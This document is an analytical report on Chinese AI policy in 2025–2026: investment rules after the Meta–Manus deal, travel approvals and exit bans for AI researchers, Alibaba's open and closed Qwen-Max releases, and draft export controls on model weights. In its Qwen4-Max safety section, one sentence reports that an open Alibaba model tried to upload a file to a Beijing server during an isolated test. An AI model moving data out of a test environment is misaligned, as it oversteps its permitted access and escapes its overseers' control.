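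- Article 2 counts individuals who live in China as investors, alongside companies. A startup founder can therefore fall under the rules personally.
- Article 13 forbids investors to transfer controlled technology abroad without permission by sending technical staff to work in another country, training people across borders or giving technical guidance from a distance.
- Article 15 provides for security reviews of overseas investments and of later sales or transfers of the assets, where these may affect national security.
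- Articles 27 and 28 let the authorities order investors to sell shares or assets in a completed deal and ban them from investing abroad for one to three years.

Article 13 describes much of what Manus did in 2025, including the kind of staff moves that some investors had previously regarded as a legal grey area, according to Mayer Brown. In April the NDRC had to treat the sale of a Singapore company as foreign investment in China, but Article 15 now lets regulators also review a sale as the disposal of an overseas asset. Morrison Foerster's *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* (2026) concludes that China may review even a deal or restructuring that takes place entirely offshore, wherever the company is registered. Other AI startups that have moved abroad could therefore face a review when they try to sell.

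The fines would hurt far less than an order to sell. The maximum for making a prohibited investment is 1% of the amount invested, according to Charltons' *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026). *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* (trackingpeoplesdaily, 2026) translates the maximum as 10%, but the Chinese text printed with the translation gives 10 per mille, or 1%. On a $2 billion investment, the fine would be at most $20 million, which a large company could easily afford.

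The Financial Express' *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026), a Reuters story, presents the regulation as aimed at moves like Manus's, a practice often called "Singapore-washing". The order against Meta can hardly have prompted the regulation, because drafting must have begun well before the order. The Ministry of Justice, the NDRC and MOFCOM say Premier Li Qiang signed the regulation on 5 May, eight days after the order, and officials described three rounds of consultation with more than 100 bodies. The Manus deal may have influenced the later drafts.

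AI was only one of the concerns behind the regulation, which covers every industry and lets China retaliate against countries and companies that discriminate against Chinese investors. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted by Reuters, saw a growing worry about money leaving China. The June text does not set the thresholds or procedure for the new reviews, so how strictly the rules apply to AI will depend on further measures.

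### Protecting technology or deterring founders

Zhou defends the order on the grounds that Manus had become a strategic asset and that its sale would have strengthened an American competitor at China's expense. The United States applies similar reasoning. Its Committee on Foreign Investment can block purchases of American companies on security grounds, and a program in effect since January 2025 restricts some American investment in Chinese AI.

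Manus was an odd company to protect. It had no leading model of its own and depended on American ones. Meta also had months of access before the separation, so the order came too late to do much to keep Manus's software from it. The order makes more sense as a way to prevent future sales, since founders of other companies will now expect regulators to stop a similar deal.

That is also why the order worries investors. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, told CNBC that founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China". DeepLearning.AI's article also describes a chilling effect on founders. Investors in young companies usually hope to sell them or list their shares, and American technology companies had been among the richest possible buyers. Manus found plenty of money after losing its American buyer, as DeepSeek did in its own funding rounds, but both were already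 famous. The loss of American buyers is likely to matter more to small companies that few Chinese investors want.

The policy is meant to keep AI companies Chinese, but it may lead some founders to start their companies abroad instead. The June regulation applies to investors within China, and the case against Manus rested on technology, staff and data from its years there. Chinese regulators have much less basis for acting against a company founded abroad with a team abroad.

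These measures control who owns an AI company and where its people work, but they don't stop a company from publishing model weights. In April 2026, the same month China ordered Meta to give up Manus, DeepSeek released V4, one of China's best models, for anyone to download. Meta could get V4's weights for free, even though it could not keep Manus, a startup that had no such model.

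## Travel approval for AI researchers and their families

The 2025 travel limits at DeepSeek came through the employees' parent company, and the exit bans in the Manus case applied to two founders during an investigation. In 2026, according to Bloomberg, Chinese officials went further by starting to list AI specialists at private companies who need permission to go abroad. In September, China also brought in a regulation that lets ministries stop people from leaving the country over breaches of technology export rules. The list and the regulation are separate measures, although some news reports conflate them. Only the regulation has a public text.

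### The approvals reported in May

Bloomberg first reported in late May 2026 that government agencies had begun requiring people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before traveling overseas. According to the story, which The Straits Times carried as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, those affected included startup founders, researchers and executives.

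Officials were choosing people by their importance to the country, not only by rank or employer. A young engineer who had worked out a key training method could be on the list while a vice-president in charge of advertising was not. No published rule sets out which work leads to a listing. If the restriction applies to the person rather than the job, changing jobs would not remove it.

Such controls had long applied to state employees and nuclear scientists but were unusual at private firms. Some private-sector AI engineers already had to report their travel plans, though they did not necessarily need permission.

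Bloomberg's report cites only people familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg. Other outlets repeated the story without adding sources, including The Decoder in *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Bloomberg's sources described a rule for selected individuals, although the opening of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* suggests it covers everyone working on AI at a private firm. Bloomberg could not establish how far down the ranks the list goes. It also did not identify the agencies that give approval or say whether border police or employers enforce the rule.

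### The exit rules of 15 September

The official text is a 19-article regulation on entering and leaving the country, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. Premier Li Qiang signed it on 22 July 2026 as Order No. 841, according to People's Daily, and Xinhua published the full text on 31 July. It took effect on 15 September. Article 1 names the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, as the regulation's main legal basis.

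Most of the regulation has little to do with AI and covers warnings about dangerous destinations, false visa applications by foreigners, and agencies that handle travel documents. The provision on technology is the third paragraph of Article 4. It allows MOFCOM or another competent department of the State Council to forbid a citizen to leave the country if the citizen "violates export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations" in a way that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security". The quoted English is from *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), a machine translation edited by Sinocism, a newsletter on China.

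Press summaries often left out the first condition. An AFP story in The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), opens with exit bans on people "deemed to endanger" industrial or technological security. The provision itself is narrower because it requires a violation. Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026) concludes that authorities may not bar someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. A researcher who has broken no export rule should therefore fall outside this provision, however important their work.

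Even so, the provision gives officials wide discretion. The same article allows an exit ban for passport fraud only after the person has served a detention penalty, but it sets no such requirement for technology violations. A ministry can apparently decide on its own that someone has broken the rules. The older, broader law also remains in force. CISTEC, a Japanese center, holds that officials can impose a ban without a breach of export rules. That view fits the older law better than the new provision.

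The regulation sets no time limit for a technology-related ban, while bans for passport fraud and crimes abroad last between six months and three years. National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* notes that the government has not issued implementing rules, which might clarify how long a technology-related ban can last. It also contrasts the bans with American export controls, which regulate what technical information a person shares but generally do not stop the person from traveling.

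Article 6 requires the authority that imposes an exit ban to tell the person in writing about the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the available remedies. But the regulation doesn't specify where to appeal or by when, and the authority can withhold the notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. That exception could cover many technology cases. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned in an Associated Press story carried by ETV Bharat, *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), that officials define national security so broadly that people could easily face bans without these basic protections.

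On 10 September, before the rules took effect, Chinese officials sought to reassure the public that ordinary tourism, family visits and study abroad would continue as before, according to HK01's *中國9月15日出入境新規引關注 官方澄清非閉關鎖國*. They also promised written reasons and a right of appeal to people whom officers advise against traveling to dangerous places, but this promise did not clearly extend to technology bans.

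UDN's *中國出入境新規9月15日實施 涉管制技術者難出國門* reports that critics online complained that opaque border controls would now count as law enforcement, and that the power to stop travelers had passed down to county police. The second complaint is wrong about technology bans, which only State Council departments can impose. But Article 3 gives local police a different power that could affect engineers. Travelers must give a true reason for their trip, officers may ask for electronic data to check it, and a false statement can lead to refusal. An engineer who claimed to be going on holiday but was traveling to a job interview could be refused.

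The new provision will reach more people as China's export rules expand, because there are more rules that AI engineers and managers can break. The law firm Han Kun links the provision to the June regulation on outbound investment, which limits sending technical staff abroad. ChinaTalk explains that since October, companies have also had to register exports of the listed AI technologies, including exports already under way. Han Kun and Mondaq advise companies to check technical employees' trips in advance. If companies follow this advice, many engineers who are on no official list will need their employer's clearance to travel.

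### Spouses and children

On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement had spread to families. Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives must get approval from Beijing even for short trips, according to Business Standard's version of the story, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. The executives include well-known startup founders and heads of companies the government considers strategically important. Two unnamed sources told Bloomberg that officials had already notified several people and that the plan was to add more over time. It was unclear whether the families of everyone on the list had to comply.

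This second report is more believable because it agrees with the first, but both come from the same newsroom, and the ministry again did not respond. The new exit regulation does not confirm either report, since it contains no rule on relatives and creates no general system of approval before travel.

Restricting relatives' travel is more useful for making sure that executives come back, since few people emigrate without their family, than for protecting technical secrets. It does little to protect those secrets directly because most spouses and children know nothing about training a large model. Officials may also worry that a foreign government could detain or pressure a relative, as they reportedly feared for the executives in 2025. Families of nuclear scientists and senior staff at state companies already face similar limits.

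### From advice to approval and exit bans

| Date | Measure | People covered | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Advice to avoid the United States and its allies, with reports on any necessary trips | Top AI founders and researchers | Unnamed sources |
| Before May 2026; start unknown | Duty to report overseas travel | Some private-sector AI engineers | Unnamed sources |
| May 2026 | Approval before overseas travel | Selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms | Unnamed sources |
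| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for export violations that may endanger industrial or technological security | All Chinese citizens | Published regulation |
| 28 September 2026 | Approval before overseas travel, including short trips | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Unnamed sources |

The dates for the approvals are when Bloomberg reported them, so the restrictions themselves began somewhat earlier.

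An approval requirement restricts engineers much more than the earlier advice and reporting rules did. An engineer advised not to travel can still go, and one who has to report a trip can report it and leave. An engineer who needs approval has to wait for an answer, and an official can block the trip by not replying. The approval requirement also applies to overseas travel in general, unlike the 2025 advice.

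The September regulation punishes violations rather than requiring people to seek permission. The Russian broadcaster RTVI, drawing on the Financial Times, writes that officials had largely applied such limits administratively and that the mechanism now has its own legal basis. That is true of exit bans for export violations, but the approval list still has no published rule behind it. An engineer refused permission for a holiday would have no rule to cite in an appeal, while someone under an exit ban could at least argue that no violation had taken place.

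### What the state may be trying to prevent

Official statements emphasize leaks. In a Q&A published by Xinhua, officials from three departments said that some people had left China in breach of the rules and then illegally transferred technology abroad. Cheng Xiezhong, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, defended the new grounds for exit bans as necessary and urgent, according to 世界新聞網. Bloomberg's sources also said preventing leaks was a key policy goal.

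Fear of losing staff to foreign companies explains the controls on family travel better than fear of leaks does. Officials worried only about careless or deliberate disclosure would have little reason to control the travel of an engineer's family. American companies can offer far more money than most Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware mentions Meta's bonus offers of $100 million and one founder's claim that Meta had offered him $1.25 billion over four years. Selecting people by their individual importance also fits this explanation, because they are the people a foreign company would most want to hire.

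The travel approvals reportedly also affect the families of founders and company heads. These executives are less likely to take a job at Meta than to move or sell a whole company, as the founders of Manus did. Bloomberg reports that officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after that deal, although its sources did not necessarily link the travel approvals to it. Preventing departures also helps prevent leaks, because an engineer who moves to a foreign rival takes years of know-how along.

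Like the passport limits at DeepSeek, the approvals leave engineers free to join a Chinese rival. ByteDance was offering special stock options to retain its AI team, and a robotics startup advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist, according to Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up*.

A third possibility is that Beijing is starting to treat AI laboratories like defense institutes. The restrictions on individuals and their families resemble those on nuclear scientists. But defense institutes also do secret work for the state and limit what their staff can publish. Bloomberg describes nothing of that kind at the AI companies, which remain private, and several of them kept releasing model weights. So far the state seems to have applied the travel rules of a defense institute to these companies, but little else. Formal secrecy grades for private engineers, or official review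 of their papers before publication, would be much better evidence that Beijing fully treats the labs as defense institutes.

The best-supported explanation is that Beijing wants to keep important people and companies from leaving, and expects this to prevent the most damaging leaks as well.

### Effects on hiring and careers

The number of people on the list and the share of requests that officials refuse are unknown. The system is mainly a way for the state to track who is going where if officials approve almost every trip within a few days, but it comes close to a travel ban if they refuse often. It is also unknown whether Chinese researchers now attend fewer conferences abroad or whether laboratories have more trouble hiring.

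Most of the people quoted by name are outside the affected group. Miles Zheng, described only as a Beijing resident, said he felt no panic about the September rules until warnings filled his social media, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), which republished part of a Globe and Mail report. His account is evidence of public alarm, but not of any change at AI laboratories. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how China applies the new powers only once there were cases.

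The data on researchers' movements are too old to measure the effect of the travel approvals. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a story from The New York Times, reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one made the opposite journey. That figure is for the year before the approvals and seems to reflect China's difficulty in attracting foreigners more than any loss of its own staff. Liu's *The returnees* (2026) reports that a growing number of AI researchers are returning to China, but it appeared in early June, about a week after Bloomberg's first report. The people it describes had almost certainly decided to return before they could have read about the approvals.

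Bloomberg and Tom's Hardware both warn that the policy could drive away some of the people it is meant to keep. Officials restrict travel for people they consider important, so an ambitious engineer has a reason to go abroad before becoming prominent. A Chinese researcher working in California has a similar reason not to return, since a senior job in China could lead to the same restrictions. China would then keep its current experts but lose some of the next generation.

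The argument is plausible, but leaving early has drawbacks. A recent graduate has much less to offer a foreign employer than the engineer behind a famous model. The Trump administration has also made it harder for American companies to hire foreign researchers, while China has introduced generous research grants and a visa for scientists. Some engineers who would like to leave may therefore not find a better option abroad.

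Li, an analyst at RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, expected restrictions by both countries to hurt less famous people most. Elite researchers and founders might still have the contacts and money to move, while students and mid-career engineers became less mobile, according to ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a summary of a CNA article. Bloomberg's reports suggest the opposite for people on the Chinese list, who need permission because they are prominent. Both could be right, because visa rules mostly obstruct people without connections, while the approval list targets well-connected people.

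## Alibaba's Qwen-Max: closed, opened in August 2026, closed again in November

The travel rules keep researchers in China but leave their companies free to publish models. On 16 November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, the best model in its Qwen family, without releasing the weights. It had released the weights of the previous version, Qwen3.8-Max, in August, but until then it had kept all of its "Max" models, the largest in the family, closed. The November launch may therefore be a return to Alibaba's earlier practice rather than a result of state pressure, although it came exactly one month after the government proposed export controls on AI models.

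### Two product lines since 2024

Qwen has had both open and closed models since at least 2024, according to 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article by Tencent's technology news service. The Qwen team's description of its first generation that year distinguished a "large open-source model", Qwen-72B (72 billion parameters), from a "large closed-source model". The team later offered Qwen-Max-0428 only through its chat site and API. Alibaba did the same with Qwen2.5-Max in 2025, while publishing the smaller Qwen2.5-72B.

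| Model | Launch | Total parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Max models, including Qwen-Max-0428 | 2024 | no figure | closed |
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | no figure | closed |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | over 1 trillion | closed |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 20 April 2026 | no figure | closed |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | no figure | closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | open from 13 August 2026 |
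| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | 2.4 trillion, plus 328 billion in a lookup table | closed |

Qwen3-Max was the first of these models with a published size. It had more than 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens (word fragments), according to The Daily Star's *Alibaba launches its largest AI model* (2025). Alibaba promoted its open models without hiding that its best model was closed. In the announcement of Qwen3-Max, reproduced in Alam Rakamy's *Alibaba Cloud Unveils Strategic Roadmaps for the Next Generation AI Innovations*, the company also said it had published over 300 models since 2023 and that users had downloaded them more than 600 million times.

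Alibaba continued this pattern in the spring of 2026, publishing a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, three days before it previewed the closed Qwen3.6-Max (CnTechPost, *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview with stronger instruction-following capabilities*, 2026). In May it presented Qwen3.7-Max at its cloud summit, along with new AI chips and data-center servers. The open models presumably helped Alibaba attract developers, some of whom would later pay for a stronger model in its cloud.

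### The spring 2026 debate

Alibaba's flagship since September 2025, Qwen3-Max, was already closed, so some writers were mistaken to see the closed models of that spring as a break with the past. Doolpa's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* (2026) described the April preview as the first closed flagship in Qwen's history, and Graham Webster wrote in Transpacifica that Alibaba had kept its best model proprietary "for the first time".

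The mistake is understandable because a company's largest model is not always its most capable. The Decoder's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3-Max-Preview, its largest language model yet* names Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507, whose weights were public, as Alibaba's previous top model. So for part of 2025, Alibaba's flagship was open even though the Max tier was closed. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* says Alibaba's top models had been closed since late 2025, which is more accurate but still about a year before the export draft.

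In the spring, discussion of the closed preview was mostly about money. The news site crypto.news, a weak source on Chinese AI, connected the preview with Alibaba's decision to end free use of Qwen Code, its programming tool. It also mentioned a new license from another Chinese company, MiniMax, that required approval for commercial use. It saw both as signs that Chinese companies were moving away from the free access that had won them users. Webster also thought Alibaba had acted for business reasons.

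### The opening in August

Alibaba broke with past practice in August by publishing the weights of a Max model. It had previewed Qwen3.8-Max through its paid services in mid-July. It launched the full version on 3 August and planned to release the weights the following week, according to Quartz (2026). It released them on 13 August. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* called the decision to open the model a change of business strategy.

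Competition is the most likely reason Alibaba released the weights. Moonshot AI had published the weights of Kimi K3, a larger model, on 27 July, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks*. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* described Alibaba's release as an answer to Moonshot. Once developers could download a comparable model from a rival, Alibaba had less to gain from keeping its own closed and risked losing their attention if it did.

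Alibaba still kept some advantages for its cloud service. 华尔街见闻 reports that the downloadable model handles only text, while the cloud version also accepts images and has built-in tools. The downloadable model always reasons at length before answering, but cloud customers can turn this off for simple requests. The cloud version accepts up to a million tokens at a time by default, about four times the downloadable model's limit without an extension.

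The license also protected Alibaba's cloud business. Most users could run the model, modify it and sell products based on it. But a company that sold access to AI models, or an AI assistant for office work, needed separate permission from Alibaba if its corporate group had earned more than $50 million over twelve months. Many earlier Qwen models were released under Apache 2.0, a standard license without such conditions. The full version of Qwen3.8-Max needs at least two servers with the latest AI chips, so cloud providers were among the companies most likely to run it. The large ones needed Alibaba's permission to sell access to it.

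### The launch of Qwen4-Max

TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) reports that Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and made it generally available five days later. The new model is cheaper to run because it uses 71 billion of its parameters for each token, compared with 95 billion in Qwen3.8-Max. Its main network is the same size as its predecessor's, at 2.4 trillion parameters. A Korean developer, 박 (2026), notes in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* that another 328 billion belong to a separate table in which the model looks up short word patterns. Counting that table, Qwen4-Max is somewhat larger than the model Alibaba published in August.

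The model is strong but doesn't lead the field. It came first in 4 of the 16 benchmark comparisons that Alibaba ran and published, according to 박. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 did better in the other 12.

Alibaba's launch post for Qwen4-Max does not mention publishing the model's weights and promises only that smaller models from the same generation will be open. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* reports that the press release made the same promise, without sizes or dates. Alibaba began to keep it on 4 December by releasing Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. IT之家's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型* reports that the model has a permissive Apache 2.0 license and that a compressed version can run on a single graphics card.

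Press accounts of the launch differ on how unusual it was. The summary of *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the closed model with "earlier Qwen flagships". The contrast holds for Qwen3.8-Max, but Qwen3-Max and the two spring releases were also closed. TecAdmin says that Qwen4-Max continues a pattern of API-only Max models, but does not mention that Alibaba had released the previous one with open weights.

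The public statements give no reason for withholding the weights. Bloomberg's launch story, which The Straits Times ran as *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, gives none either and mentions no government instruction. That doesn't rule one out, since a private instruction might never become public. The possible motives have to be judged by how well each fits what Alibaba did.

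### Cloud revenue

Customers can buy a closed model only from its maker or from sellers its maker approves. Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max through its API, by subscription and inside its own office and programming apps. Outside China, the API costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, with slightly lower prices in some regions. According to 박, the input price is a quarter lower than Qwen3.8-Max's.

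Low prices make sense for a company that wants many customers for its data centers. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, aims to build 20 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032. If Alibaba published Qwen4-Max, other hosts could sell the same model and take some of those customers. A license like the one for Qwen3.8-Max would require large hosts to ask permission but let smaller ones compete freely. Alibaba might also struggle to enforce the license in foreign courts.

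All of this was also true in August, but Alibaba still published its flagship. Pressure from Moonshot's Kimi K3 can explain that decision, but Moonshot was still a strong competitor in November. Alibaba may have found that the attention it gained from an open flagship didn't make up for the lost sales. Sales figures for Qwen3.8-Max before and after 13 August would help test this.

Alibaba may also have wanted to protect a new design. Qwen3.8-Max was an enlarged version of an architecture that Alibaba had already published with Qwen3.5, so its weights gave competitors few new ideas. Qwen4-Max has a new design in three areas, and Alibaba released no technical report with it. However, the small model Alibaba published in December also uses the Qwen4 architecture, so the company evidently did not mind showing competitors much of the design. It withheld the large trained model, which is what customers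 pay for.

### Safety and the changed training data

Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max's training data for defensive cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and fixing software flaws, but removed data intended to improve its skill at cyberattacks, Stan reports. It also added training to reduce the risk of the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Alibaba found no evidence in internal tests that the model would significantly increase a user's ability to carry out dangerous tasks, according to the Vietnamese news article *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* in Kiến Thức.

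Alibaba had reasons to worry about its reputation for safety. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Bloomberg linked the new measures to a series of incidents that had raised concern about the cyber risks of open-weight models. The research company SemiAnalysis also found in October that leading Chinese developers had published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models. Two of Alibaba's competitors, Tencent and Moonshot, announced similar limits on their models' attack capabilities at about the same time.

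In these accounts, Alibaba describes the safety measures as improvements to the model, not as a reason for keeping it closed. The measures would matter more if the company published the weights, because it could then no longer watch for dangerous requests and refuse them.

The changed data may therefore have more to do with the smaller open models, which, according to the launch post, come from the same line and use the same generation of training techniques. Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Overnight*, relaying a South China Morning Post report, describes the safeguards as an attempt to balance safety with the release of open models.

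A cautious company might still both remove the data and withhold the weights, because someone with the weights could train the missing attack skills back into the model. Alibaba's cloud customers cannot do this because, as TecAdmin notes, the company does not offer further training of Qwen4-Max. But Alibaba had accepted a similar risk with Qwen3.8-Max three months earlier. Cohere's complaint does little to explain the change, since it concerned a different model and Alibaba has continued to publish smaller models. Safety may have influenced the decision, but there is little evidence that it was the deciding factor.

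### The export draft

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max a month after the export draft came out. The model exceeds the draft's two-trillion-parameter threshold, while the model that Alibaba did publish, with 35 billion parameters, is far below it. Alibaba had also reportedly attended MOFCOM's July meetings about limiting foreign access, and such limits might have covered Qwen4-Max, which was then unreleased.

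But Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max, which is also over the threshold, about five weeks after Reuters reported those meetings. Evidently, officials had not yet persuaded the company to hold back its flagship. In November, the proposed license requirements were still a draft. The duty to register exports was already in force, but DeepSeek had completed a registration for open releases in October, so the duty alone did not prevent a laboratory from planning an open release.

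Alibaba also continued to sell foreigners access to its best model. TecAdmin lists API prices for Singapore, Virginia, Frankfurt and Tokyo. These sales are hard to reconcile with an order to keep Qwen4-Max out of foreign hands, though officials could have objected only to publishing the weights. But if the model runs on servers in those regions, Alibaba has already placed copies of the weights outside mainland China, although under its own control.

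Alibaba could also have held back without any instruction. A company that expects a license requirement has good reason to wait for the final rules before it publishes a model file that it can never recall. This is the most plausible way the draft could have affected the launch. Alibaba's decision to publish a small Qwen4 model while selling the large one fits this explanation but provides little support for it, because the company has divided its models in much the same way since 2024.

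Commercial interest best explains Alibaba's decisions to open or close Qwen-Max, including those made in the years before the state proposed any control on model weights. The draft controls may have given Alibaba another reason to close it again in November.

### Qwen-Max as a sign of state pressure

Alibaba kept the weights of nearly every Max model closed before the draft appeared, so there was good reason to expect that Qwen4-Max might be closed even without the new rules. Its closure is therefore weak evidence that the rules changed Alibaba's behavior.

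In July, Webster had said that closed-only models from laboratories that "previously put out their top product openly" would be a sign of government limits. Qwen4-Max fits that description, but mainly because of a single open release three months earlier. A closed flagship from DeepSeek or Moonshot would be a much clearer sign, because both have regularly published their best models.

The November decision was still a closure, whatever the reason for it. Foreign developers could download Alibaba's best model in August, but they can use its successor only through Alibaba's own services. The government could now order Alibaba to cut off their access, whether or not it had any part in the decision.

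Alibaba could still publish the weights of Qwen4-Max. It published those of Qwen3.8-Max about four weeks after the first preview, although it had announced that release in advance. If Alibaba publishes the Qwen4-Max weights soon after the government settles the rules, the draft rules probably caused the delay.

Another useful test would be a Qwen4 model with one trillion parameters that is nearly as good as Qwen4-Max. Such a model would fall below the threshold in the draft but compete with the flagship for paying customers. If Alibaba kept it closed too, cloud revenue would be the more likely reason. If Alibaba published it and still withheld only models above two trillion parameters, the export rules would look much more important.

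## The draft export controls on AI models

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, a day after public comments closed on a proposal to put AI models under export control. The proposal would require a Chinese company to get a license before sending the weights of a very large or very capable model abroad, and would ban the export of certain other AI technologies. MOFCOM had been discussing such limits with companies since about June.

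### The July reports

Reuters revealed the talks on 7 July, in a story The Straits Times ran as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). MOFCOM led the meetings, and NDRC officials, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended. All three of Reuters' unnamed sources said the talks were about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two said the limits might cover closed models as well as more open ones.

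Only one source said that officials had discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offense under the national security law. The same source said they had also discussed new restrictions on who may fund Chinese AI startups. The October proposal contains neither idea, but this is weak evidence against the source, because a government would not put criminal penalties or investment rules in an export catalogue. Reuters also reported that China had begun investigating other AI startups that, like Manus, had moved abroad, to see whether they had broken export control laws.

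Two weeks later, the Financial Times published its own account. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarized it in English, and a Taiwanese summary, 聯合新聞網's *陸將嚴控AI技術出口 研議限制模型訓練關鍵數據轉移至海外*, gives more detail. The Financial Times's sources said the measures might go into the next version of the export catalogue. The October proposal dealt with most of the same subjects, though its measures were often milder.

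| Under discussion in July, according to the Financial Times | Proposed or introduced in October |
|---|---|
| Stop foreign users from downloading weights, but let them use the models through the cloud | License to export the weights of frontier models, with simplified approval for open-source releases; no license for use through the cloud |
| Limit transfers of key training data abroad | Export bans or licenses for models trained on sensitive Chinese data |
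| Stop foreign chipmakers from manufacturing advanced Chinese designs | License to export chip design technology, with simplified approval for manufacturing abroad |
| Limit foreign purchases of strategic companies, such as makers of AI agents | Registration before control of a listed technology passes to a foreign owner |

The close match makes the July reports much more credible. It also suggests that the companies had some influence. According to the Financial Times, some of them had told officials that the stricter options could slow China's AI development. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, quotes two lawyers who took part in the consultations. They said that officials had kept adjusting the AI entries since a first draft some months earlier and had adopted many of the companies' suggestions. A state media outlet has an interest in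 presenting the process as consultative, but the change between July and October supports the lawyers' account. The ban on downloads may also have been only one of several options from the start.

### The American limits and the fear of Mythos

In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable and Mythos, the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The administration lifted the controls on Fable, which is meant for the general public, after Anthropic added safeguards. Mythos is designed for cybersecurity professionals, and in early July only some "trusted" American organizations could use it.

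Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. State media voiced similar concerns, and Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, said China needed its own Mythos.

This fear is an odd reason to restrict Chinese exports, because keeping Chinese models at home does not protect Chinese software from an American model. Mythos may have influenced the draft less directly, if officials concluded from it that a sufficiently good model is a weapon and that a Chinese equivalent should not be available to everyone. The draft's entries on malicious code and on finding software flaws fit that explanation, but its entries on memory chips do not.

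The Chinese draft differs from the American order, which stopped foreigners from using two closed Anthropic models. Under the draft, foreigners could still use even the most advanced models through an app or API, and the license requirement would apply only when the technology itself left China.

The dates do not show whether the American order prompted the Chinese rules. The order came before 22 June, when a Shenzhen government trade bulletin listed it among the week's American measures. According to 玉渊谭天, work on the draft began in the first half of 2026, which could be before or after the order.

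### Forty technologies

On 16 October, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The text appears in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). The proposal would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and require a license for the other 26. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts 6 bans and 17 license requirements among the proposed AI entries. Only the registration duty is already in force.

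MOFCOM describes the revision as routine work in its official Q&A. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant at Ankura China Advisors, told Bloomberg that it was "more than routine maintenance", and comparisons with earlier revisions support his view. The 2023 revision removed 34 entries and added only 4, according to the law firm Han Kun. ChinaTalk (2026) found no earlier revision in which MOFCOM required registration while the additions were still in draft.

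AI models are also an unusual addition to the catalogue, which in recent years has mostly covered fields in which China dominates world production, such as rare earths, magnets and battery materials. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, translated the current version in *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) and took its new battery entries as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in battery technology. In AI, Chinese companies are close behind the American leaders but do not dominate.

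The list of AI entries below follows the English summary in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin. Most entries apply only above a stated level of performance.

| Field | Proposed export ban | Proposed license requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on sensitive data | Models offered as a service after training on China's "core data" | Models offered as a service after training on "important data" |
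| Frontier models | None | Weights, source code, architecture and other core technology of models that meet any of three tests |
| AI agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems | Planning, cooperation between agents, tool use and strategic decision making |
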